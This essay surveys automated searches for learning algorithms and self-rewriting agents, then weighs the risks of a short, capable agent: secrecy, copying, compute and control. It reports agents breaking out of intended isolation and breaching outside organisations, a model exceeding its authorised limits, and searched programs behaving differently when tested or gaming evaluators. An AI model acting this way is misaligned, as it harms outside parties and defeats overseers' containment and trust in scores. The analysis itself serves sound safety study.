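To understand the winning program, Real and colleagues first removed redundant lines automatically. They then deleted pieces of what remained to see whether performance dropped, or inserted those pieces into simpler programs. The useful pieces resembled known techniques, such as adding noise to the input and making every learning step the same size. In another experiment, with ten kinds of object, 24 of 30 runs produced programs that set their learning speed from the average of their own weights, and the researchers could not explain why.

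The winning program uses one set of weights during training and another, the sum of all past weights, during the test. It loads the summed weights at the end of Predict and restores the ordinary ones at the start of Learn. The test never runs Learn, so the summed weights stay in place. This is harmless, and human designers use averaged weights in a similar way. But nobody had designed the search to look for programs that behave differently in training and testing. It kept this one because the difference raised its score.

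The search also kept programs that worked partly by coincidence. A program might calculate its learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a good value on the test tasks but would have a bad one elsewhere. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

### One extra term in a formula

An image classifier takes no actions, so it is not an agent. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied the same evolutionary method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They searched only for the loss function, the formula whose value training is designed to minimize. People supplied the neural network, the method for adjusting it and the rule for choosing actions.

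Their starting point was a well-known algorithm called DQN. In DQN, a network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Once the agent has taken the action, it has received a reward r and reached a new situation s′, which allows a better-informed estimate Y:

$$Y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{targ}}(s', a'), \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - Y$$

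Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Q_targ is an older copy of the network that stays fixed while training adjusts Q. DQN's loss is δ², so training moves each estimate toward Y.

The search considered formulas of up to 20 operations. It ran on 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 formulas by training an agent with each one. The tests were small control problems and grid worlds with doors, keys and moving obstacles. The best-known result, which the researchers named DQNReg, is

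$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\, Q(s,a)$$

The added term pushes all estimates down. Co-Reyes and colleagues say it works because it counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards. They note that their agents' estimates end up well below the true values.

A little algebra gives a more exact description. Completing the square turns the formula into

$$L = \big(Q(s,a) - (Y - 0.05)\big)^2 + 0.1\,Y - 0.0025$$

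Training treats Y as fixed, so the last two terms don't affect what the network learns. The rest is DQN's own loss with the target lowered by 0.05, which is the same as subtracting 0.05 from every reward. If Y is 0.99, DQN pulls the estimate toward 0.99 and DQNReg pulls it toward 0.94.

In a grid world where the only reward is for reaching the goal, this penalizes every wasted step. If the estimates start near 0, it also makes actions that have led nowhere look worse than actions the agent hasn't tried. That may partly explain why DQNReg solved some tasks on which the other methods never received any reward.

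It also means that agents trained with DQNReg pursue a slightly different reward from the one the search used to score them. An agent that could end an episode early would have a reason to do so whenever it expected less than about 0.05 reward per further step. The difference is small, and anyone can find it because the formula is short. A similar shift could be much harder to notice in a learning rule too large to read.

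#### Transfer and the choice of test

DQNReg beat DQN on all four Atari video games in the comparison, although the search had used no games with images. In Boxing it scored 100 against DQN's 88, and in Road Runner about 65,500 against 39,500. This evidence is limited because it covers only four games and the scores for the older methods came from earlier papers.

What the search found depended on the test problems. When the researchers started from random formulas and tested them only on balancing a pole on a cart, the search found DQN's loss without the discount γ, because this version could reach the maximum score. When they added a second problem, landing a spacecraft, the search rediscovered DQN's loss exactly. Starting from DQN instead of random formulas raised the final training score by 40 percent on a set of five problems, so this search improved an existing algorithm more easily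 than it found one from scratch.

### A learning rule that is itself a network

A formula of 20 operations can't express every useful way to learn. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2020, proposed searching for an entire update rule, which specifies what an agent should predict about its future and how it should learn from those predictions. In DQN, by contrast, people decided in advance that the agent should predict its total reward.

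Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a much larger version of this idea, which they published in *Nature*. Their learning rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network. They call it the meta-network to distinguish it from the networks of the agents that it trains. The search works as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random numbers, so at first it is a useless learning rule.
2. Hundreds of agents play in their own environments. Each makes some predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
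3. The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines the loss for both its predictions and its behavior. The agent updates itself accordingly.
4. The search estimates how a small change to each number in the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, and changes the numbers in the direction that helps.
5. The process repeats. When it ends, people can use the finished meta-network to train new agents.

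Evolutionary searches make random changes and test the results, whereas step 4 calculates which changes to make. But this method can only adjust numbers, and one can't make a line of code 1 percent more like another line. The more efficient method therefore produces networks, and anyone who wants a short program has to use random changes or find another source of good proposals.

#### How well it worked

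The researchers first used the 57 Atari games of a standard benchmark to produce a rule called Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on these games, higher than earlier human-designed rules. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

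This impressive score comes from the same games on which the search developed the rule. Every new agent still had to learn each game from scratch, so the rule could not simply contain the right moves, but it may well suit Atari games better than others. The results on other benchmarks are better evidence of generality. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections not used in its search. The researchers then added these to the Atari games to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search had used. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it improved with more environments, greater variety among them and more experience. It also worked for agents much larger than those in the search.

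This is the clearest case of an automated search finding a better general learning rule than people had. It is much weaker evidence that search can find a short one, because the researchers chose to represent the rule as a network, which can be more flexible than simple equations. They understand only part of what the rule does. The agents make predictions whose meaning was not specified, and these turned out to carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's own choices would become. This describes what the agents learn to predict, but doesn't explain why this way of learning is better.

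DiscoRL is also not an agent. Like AIXI-tl's code, it contains none of the skill of the players it trains, and each player needs its own network and a great deal of practice. But its size has not made it hard to copy. The researchers released the code and the parameters of Disco103 under an open license, so anyone can download them without repeating the search.

#### From a network back to a formula

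People have sometimes turned a learned rule into a short one. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), researchers started with a family of reinforcement-learning methods that share a mathematical form and learned one function within that form. They then studied the learned function and used what they saw to write a closed-form algorithm, which performed as well as the best methods in simulated control tasks.

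So a search through networks can lead to a short program if somebody understands the result. In this case that took human insight, but researchers are also automating the step. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares evolving a learning rule as a network, asking a language model to write one as code, and distilling a network into a formula. According to the paper, few earlier studies had compared such methods directly.

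### Language models that suggest the changes

Random changes to a program nearly always make it worse, but a language model trained on a large amount of human code can suggest changes that at least make sense. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models in this way. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score. The system gives a model some of the best programs so far with their scores, prompts it for an improvement, runs the result and stores it.

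*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model providing the mutations. These mutations are far better than random ones. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system of this type, used smaller models and needed millions of suggestions to develop functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can develop programs of hundreds of lines. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

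In one case AlphaEvolve developed something close to a learning algorithm. The goal was to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. AlphaEvolve developed a program that looks for such methods by adjusting numbers step by step, as in training a neural network. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the technical paper, this took 15 successive changes to the program's starting values, its loss function and the way it adjusts its numbers. The program found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, which dates from 1969.

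Google DeepMind has also used the system to find learning algorithms for games in which players have hidden information, such as poker. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes one of them, VAD-CFR, a variant of regret minimization, which is a method that repeatedly shifts toward the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. VAD-CFR changes how much weight old rounds get when the results are volatile. It beat the best algorithms available for comparison, and its mechanisms are non-intuitive, according to the paper's summary. Like DQNReg, VAD-CFR modifies a method that people had already worked on for years.

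#### What Google says it has gained

AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of the language models on which it runs. These are Google DeepMind's own figures about its own systems:

- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23 percent and cut the total training time by 1 percent.
- Changes to low-level code made another standard component of language models up to 32.5 percent faster.
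- A simple rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

The company says it values the scheduling rule partly because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

We can use the first figure to estimate how quickly this kind of self-improvement could go. If making a component 23 percent faster saves only 1 percent of the total time, the component took up roughly a twentieth of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5 percent. Halving the training time would take about 70 separate savings of 1 percent. This is useful engineering, and it is worth a lot of money because it is repeated over many systems, but it isn't a new way to learn. Faster training doesn't make the resulting models more capable unless Google uses the saved time to improve them.

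A larger saving may be in engineers' time. Google DeepMind says this kind of work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

#### The evaluator

AlphaEvolve can only work on problems for which somebody can write an evaluator, and writing one can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts using the system and found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the forms of reward that would guide it to valid solutions. Often they could not state in advance what they wanted, and noticed a missing requirement only when they saw the first results. A search that maximizes a score can return solutions that violate requirements its user forgot to include, and a faster search finds such solutions sooner.

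Some criteria, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to write as code. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade candidates on these criteria and add the grade to the score. This allows more kinds of tests, but a candidate can then score well by fitting the language model's biases.

Access to such systems spread quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025), published five months after AlphaEvolve, presents a free alternative that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. It also performs well for its cost when using language models that anyone can download. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to Google's cloud customers. People outside the leading laboratories can therefore run searches like these, although most users will apply them to problems like delivery routes and chip layouts.

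### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Like AIXI-tl, it depends on proofs that can't be found in practice for any interesting problem. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent changes its own code, and the new version is tested on programming problems instead of being proved better.

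Each agent in this system consists of a language model and the code around it, which gives the model its tools and instructions. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments, stays the same, and only the code changes. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files.

The system keeps an archive of all the agents that can still edit code. In each round, it picks one as a parent, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent examines the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and builds it into a copy of itself. The copy then takes a test of 10 problems and, if it passes, a longer one. Any agent in the archive can always be picked, so a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to a better agent later, as happened twice in the ancestry of the best agent.

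After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Progress soon slowed when the first agent was kept unchanged and made all the modifications. This suggests that the agents got better at improving agents.

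Scores on the problems used in a search can overstate how good the chosen agent is. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 problems that the search used but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored almost the same on both. A score of 38 percent on 50 problems has a typical sampling error of about 7 points, so a search that picks the highest of many such scores will tend to pick a lucky agent. The SWE-bench score also comes from a sample of at most 200 problems that the search had used to choose the best agent.

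#### Small changes with a large effect

The improvements are easy to understand. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file at a time and replace a particular piece of text. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best one. A human programmer might have thought of any of these, and people had already built agents by hand that scored about as well.

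They also carried over to other settings. Zhang and colleagues put different language models into the first and the best SWE-bench agents without changing the code any further:

| Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The best SWE-bench agent also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9 percent. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

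The last row of the table probably matters most for the worry about short agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score tripled without any retraining, because the model already had most of the ability it needed and the original code made poor use of it. A search could therefore produce a sudden gain by finding a modest amount of code that makes better use of a large network. Such code might be short enough to find, fast enough to run and easy to copy. It would be useless without the network, but capable networks are widely available. This danger differs from the one AIXI-tl suggests, because the general competence comes from training on human data and only the last step comes from the search.

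#### The limits of the self-improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its language model unchanged, along with its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite their own training code, which they left out because training a model takes so much computation. Even without that, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a considerable amount in language model fees. Nobody knows whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores give little idea of what a similar search would achieve now. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues work on the approach, using what its title calls "comparative evolution" to produce self-improving coding agents.

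The researchers ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change and found no sign of harmful behavior. They warn that if the test leaves out a property such as safety, each generation can get a little worse at it while the scores go up. They also warn that after enough changes, the code may become too complicated for anyone to follow. They suggest including safety in the score and made a first attempt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. That would help only as far as somebody can measure safety, and AlphaEvolve's users have the same difficulty with their evaluators.

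### How much of the result came from the search?

One can read these cases in two ways. On the first reading, automated search now finds learning rules that nobody designed, some of them better than anything people had come up with. On the second, the searches succeed because people have already put so much into them, and the results still need large networks, a lot of data and a lot of computation. Both are true, and it helps to compare how many candidates the searches had to test. The figures in the following table are rough, and the first row is an upper estimate from the search's speed and running time:

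| Search | Candidates | Time per candidate | Source of new candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, main experiment | about 10^13 | under a thousandth of a second | random changes, starting from empty programs |
| DQNReg | 20,000 | about 1 processor-hour | random changes, starting mostly from DQN |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands | up to about 100 computing hours | a language model, starting from the user's program |
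| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | about 8 hours | a language model, starting from a working agent |

A blind search through 10^13 programs would cover every program up to about 42 bits long, or 5 characters of text. AutoML-Zero found much longer programs because evolution can build on partial successes. This counters the claim that search must take exponential time, at least where each small step improves the score. However, there may be no path of such steps to a general agent.

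The later searches tested far fewer candidates, and each took much longer to test. Fewer candidates were enough because the searches began closer to the goal and, in the last two cases, used a language model to choose promising changes. The model's choices drew on billions of learned parameters and a great deal of human code. Kosoy may therefore be right that finding a general agent from scratch is intractable, but this is little reassurance because searches no longer have to start from scratch.

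The short results, DQNReg's loss function and AutoML-Zero's 14 lines that train a tiny network, wouldn't do anything impressive without a larger system around them. DiscoRL comes closest to a general way of learning, but it is the least like a short program. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces complete agents, but nearly all their competence comes from the language model. No search has yet produced a program that is short, complete and broadly capable without a trained network inside it. This is only weak evidence that no such program exists, because AutoML-Zero's search space had no loops and hardly anyone has looked for short, complete agents at a comparable scale.

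The tests may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the search space. All these searches used a score that a computer could calculate within hours. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments for this reason, and the imagined test for superintelligence had the same problem with persuasion and long-term planning. DiscoRL suggests a way around this, because its rule became more general just from training on more kinds of environment. Anyone can keep adding environments to get a more general rule, but they may not know how general it is until somebody uses it outside those environments.

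## Whether people would run such an algorithm safely

Anyone who found a short, fast agent would have to decide whether to publish it, hide it, test it or use it. AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit that announced itself in 2026, is one group that has had to answer questions about this in public. Its core team consists of Cole Wyeth, the founder and executive director, Marcus Hutter, the research director, and Aram Ebtekar, the founding research scientist.

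The lab studies idealized agents mathematically and tries to apply the results to agents built on language models, rather than looking for a faster AIXI. One of its aims is to convince leading scientists, through rigorous argument, that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, which might eventually support a pause in development. It also wants to prototype safety measures modeled on cautious variants of AIXI, such as Boxed Myopic AI, and persuade the large AI companies to adopt them. It plans to test whether language-model agents become deceptive or seek power in the ways the theory predicts. Its funding comes from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute and from AISTOF, an AI safety fund, and Wyeth has a further grant of his own.

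*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests how such measures might carry over. A developer could make a model short-sighted by training it only on short-term feedback, or cautious by having it detect unfamiliar situations. The essay also warns that statements about AIXI hold for real systems at best asymptotically, so a theorem about AIXI would give the owner of a working agent design ideas but no guarantee of safety.

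These measures would probably suit a short descendant of AIXI better than a language model. AIXI's equation has separate parts for prediction, reward and planning, so a programmer can change one without changing the others. A trained network doesn't separate them this way. But as with Boxed Myopic AI, anyone who copied the program could undo the safety measures.

### What the lab would do with a dangerous discovery

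A commenter on the announcement asked whether things would go well if the lab made an AIXI variant that worked, and how the lab would deal with discoveries that made such agents more capable. The team replied that an AIXI variant is a theoretical construct and that approximations of AIXI are not part of its research agenda. The commenter pointed out that real systems have to decide in finite time, so the lab would surely have to work with approximations. The team agreed, but said it would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

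Another commenter proposed a version of MC-AIXI in which a language model suggests possible actions and writes the programs that define the reward. The team replied that it already had a name for basically this idea, MC-AIXI-LLM. Studying AIXI and approximating it therefore seem less separate than the team's other answer implied, although having a name for the idea doesn't mean the team had built it.

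In a more general defense, AIXI Labs granted that the worry about speeding up capabilities is "not entirely unfounded", but thought that only useless alignment research is completely free of it. The team argued that engineers usually build a capability before anyone has a theory of it, and that people need more theory to make meaningful claims about systems that don't exist yet.

That is a reasonable defense of most theoretical work, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question about what happens if the unusual case occurs. Neither the announcement nor the replies describe a procedure for that case, including who would review a worrying result before publication.

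### Has work on AIXI already made AI more capable?

The team noted that some would say people who had thought a lot about AIXI or related theory played key roles at the large AI developers. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* names Shane Legg, who studied AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who has advocated algorithmic information theory (the mathematics of program length) as a way to understand how networks generalize. This is evidence that the theory appeals to people who later build powerful systems, but much weaker evidence that any theorem about AIXI helped them build those systems.

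The company is Q Labs, a startup that, according to the team, "literally wants to create AIXI". *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* makes the milder claim that Solomonoff induction explicitly motivates the company. Q Labs' own research supports the milder claim. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a way to learn more from a fixed amount of text when computing power is plentiful. A single model stops improving after a few passes through the text, so they train many different models on it and average their predictions. They present this as a practical counterpart of Solomonoff's average over programs.

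A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose model A gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Each model gives the pair a probability of 0.05. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives each word 0.3 and the pair 0.09, nearly twice as much.

The q0 method collects its models as snapshots along a few long training runs, and most snapshots also learn from the predictions of the one before. It weights the models to predict best on text held back from training, instead of using Solomonoff's uncomputable weights. With a model of 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens (pieces of text), q0 took about 56 passes through the data to match a strong conventional average of eight models that took 256. A larger run learned about as much as a standard recipe would from 12.9 times as much text.

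A company inspired by Solomonoff induction has made language models learn more from the same data. It is unclear how much the theory contributed. The conventional average already reached a factor of about 10, and Mandal and colleagues adapted their methods of collecting and teaching snapshots from earlier work on neural networks. The procedure has no actions or rewards. Q Labs may have larger ambitions, but the paper gives no evidence that it is building an agent.

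### Publishing or keeping quiet

AIXI Labs contrasts its openness with an earlier decision by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk since long before the large AI companies existed. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares and other staff announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

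MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but easier to understand and direct. It didn't expect them to compete with existing methods. Still, this kind of research could plausibly turn up a short, capable algorithm by accident.

MIRI was concerned that it could take years to find out whether a successful theory of alignment was more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This makes results more trustworthy without making any computer faster, and an insight of this type is safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning.

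The other main reason for the policy was that researchers tended to shy away from thinking of ideas that they knew might help people build dangerous AI. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private. The policy let them explore an idea before worrying about whether to publish it.

MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. It also expected that the longer a result stayed private, the more likely somebody else would be to find it. The policy allowed exceptions. One new employee, whose research depended on working with the wider machine-learning community, announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his work would stay public by default, though he would still review possible harms before publishing. A forum response, *On MIRI's new research directions*, judged the policy sensible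 for making research progress but "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field.

By 2021–2022, MIRI was looking for more promising plans and was giving only smaller-scale support to the research it had begun in 2017. Outsiders can't tell from this whether its secrecy policy kept a dangerous idea from spreading or whether there was no such idea.

AIXI Labs publishes because it thinks superintelligence will probably arrive too soon for its theory to speed up capabilities much. MIRI accepted part of this argument in 2018, when it wrote that new theory would matter less to capabilities if deep learning was about to produce general AI anyway. But it was unwilling to commit to a policy that was safe only if time was short. AIXI Labs calls its own timelines "highly uncertain" and says its safety measures are likely to succeed only if there is slightly more time. A few extra years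 might be enough to test a safety measure but too few for a theorem to change how companies train models, so this is compatible with its reason for publishing, but only for a fairly narrow range of dates.

The argument from timelines also assumes that theory takes years to turn into a working system. Most theory does, but a short program that already ran fast would be an exception, because a reader could run it the same day.

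### Copying, remembering and rediscovering a page of code

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 100 million bits per second takes nearly two days, and a company can watch for transfers of that size or limit the speed of its outgoing connections. Copying a page of code, at 24,000 bits, takes less than a thousandth of a second over the same connection, and no monitor could pick it out by its size. A thief could also photograph the page or read it out over the telephone.

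People can also remember a short algorithm, even without memorizing its exact text. Anyone who has understood DQNReg, the learning formula that an automated search found by modifying DQN, can write it again from the description "add a tenth of the estimate to the loss". An employee who leaves a company would find it hard to forget an idea this simple, though they could never memorize a trillion parameters.

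Even if nobody leaks the algorithm, another group could rediscover it. Suppose, for illustration, that one group finds it and keeps it secret while 20 others are still searching, each with a 5 percent chance of finding it in any given year. There is an even chance that at least one of them will find it within about eight months. With only one other group searching, it would take about 13 years to reach an even chance. Secrecy therefore delays rediscovery much longer in a neglected field than in a crowded one, and a rumor that the algorithm exists would bring in more searchers.

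Recent AI research looks crowded. OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within hours of each other, and AlphaEvolve had a free rival within five months. These groups were working on famous problems or copying a known design, so an algorithm that nobody had heard of might take longer to rediscover.

One safety advantage of a short algorithm is that researchers can read a page of code and perhaps prove things about it, which they can't do with a trillion parameters. This helps only if they study the code before somebody runs it on a large computer.

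### Who could afford to run it

Computing power is the main thing that would limit the use of a short agent. The following table gives the time for various amounts of computation on one graphics card that performs 10^14 operations per second, and on 10,000 such cards working together without any loss of efficiency:

| Operations needed | One card | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3 hours | 1 second |
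| 10^20 | 12 days | 2 minutes |
| 10^22 | 3 years | 3 hours |
| 10^24 | 300 years | 12 days |
| 10^26 | 32,000 years | 3 years |

If the algorithm needed 10^26 operations to become capable, only a few companies and governments could use it, and others could keep track of them by watching large data centers. At 10^20, anyone with a good home computer could run it, so keeping the page of code secret would be the only useful way to restrict it. A more efficient algorithm or faster hardware would let more people run the same agent. Keeping the code secret and controlling the hardware can therefore partly substitute for each other, but hardware control becomes less effective over time.

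The largest q0 run made 960 passes through its text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10^21 operations, or four months on one card, not counting the extra work of learning from earlier snapshots. The method needs less data but more computation. If other descendants of Solomonoff induction follow this pattern, computing power will remain the bottleneck for longer than data.

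A copy that someone ran at home would also start with no experience of the world. This would limit it less than it limited MC-AIXI, because recorded text and video are easy to download.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered technologies of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main thought experiment, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. Among billions of people, a few would want to use it, and no ordinary police force could stop them all.

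Someone would have to want destruction to use Bostrom's bomb, but a merely careless user could run a short, dangerous agent, since they might expect it to cure a disease or make money. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies whose inventors don't see the danger until it is too late, and a short agent could belong to both that category and the bomb's.

The number of users can matter more than how careful each of them is. Suppose 20 companies have the algorithm and each has a 1 percent chance per year of running it disastrously. That would cause an average of one disaster every five years. If a million individuals have it and each is a thousand times less likely than a company to run it disastrously, the average would be ten disasters a year.

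Critics object most to Bostrom's remedy. He argues that a world with easily made weapons of mass destruction could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, and he imagines a system that watches everyone all the time. He acknowledges that such a system might itself be a catastrophe in the hands of a tyrant. He also doesn't claim to have shown that there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one.

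For a short agent, the strength of this objection depends on how much hardware the agent needs (see the table above). If it needs a large data center, governments can inspect data centers and leave home computers alone. But if it runs on one graphics card, prevention would mean monitoring everybody's computer, and many people would reasonably prefer to accept the risk, particularly while nobody knows whether such an agent exists. The arithmetic also leaves out defense. People with large computers could run the same algorithm to detect and stop copies that others run carelessly, but only if they had made their own copies safe first.

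### Would people leave a passive tool alone?

An automated search might find a short predictor instead of an agent. A predictor only answers questions, and its owners could decide to keep it that way. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the owners would face constant pressure from users to turn it into an agent.

Part of this pressure is economic. Having a person read and approve every suggestion is slow and expensive. In stock trading, for instance, a firm that lets its program trade directly will beat one that waits for a person to approve each trade. Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own experiments, decide which data to study and direct its own computation will get more from the same resources than one that passively takes what it is given. If so, an agent would eventually be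 better even at answering questions.

Turning a predictor into an agent might take little code, since AIXI's equation adds only rewards and planning to Solomonoff induction. Someone with a short, fast predictor could probably add a planner in another page of code, as MC-AIXI's programmers did with context trees, though the planner would also have to run fast.

The main objection is that the benefits Branwen describes don't require an agent with open-ended goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes a future in which many separate services provide highly capable AI, each with a limited task. For example, a program can trade shares on its own until the market closes without planning any further ahead. Commercial pressure may favor a great deal of autonomy within tasks without favoring an agent that pursues its own reward across all of them. Such an agent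 would be a poor product if it ignored what people meant by the reward.

Drexler is right that autonomy comes in degrees, but the tasks given to AI systems are getting longer. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* predicts that companies will run their systems on tasks that last weeks, with many updates from rewards, because this would be useful. The objection also assumes that most developers will behave like sensible businesses, but if anyone could run the algorithm, one user curious about the open-ended version would be enough for it to be run unsafely.

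### The record of 2026

Companies with powerful agents have shown both carelessness and restraint. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached several outside organizations during tests it had misconfigured. Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI paused some training again in September, after an agent got around its network restrictions. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

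In February, before these incidents, Anthropic had revised its safety policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The failures of isolation are the most relevant to the worry about short agents, because testing a new agent in a sealed environment is the obvious precaution. In these cases, experts with large budgets and good reasons to be careful took that precaution and made mistakes. Their setups were far less strict than the room designed for Boxed Myopic AI, and a hobbyist's would probably be even less strict.

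The pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety. But they came after something had gone wrong, and they were possible because each company controlled the only copies of its model. If an agent that fits on a page of code escaped from a test, the people who found it could stop their own experiments, but that wouldn't stop the copies other people had. The change in Anthropic's policy also suggests that a promise to hold back is difficult to keep when rivals haven't made it, and anyone using a freely available algorithm would have more potential rivals than any company has now.

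All of this is weak evidence about how safely people would use an algorithm that anyone could run. Large companies have security teams, lawyers, reputations and employees who may speak to the press, and most individuals have none of these. But companies also face pressure from investors and competitors to move fast, which hobbyists don't. The record also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed.

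How companies behaved would still matter even if everybody had the code. The same algorithm would presumably be more capable on 10,000 cards than on one, so for some time the most dangerous copies would probably be in large data centers. A company that found a short agent first might also be the only one able to run it at full strength for months or years. The precautions it took then would affect what everyone else knew about the agent before they could afford to do the same.
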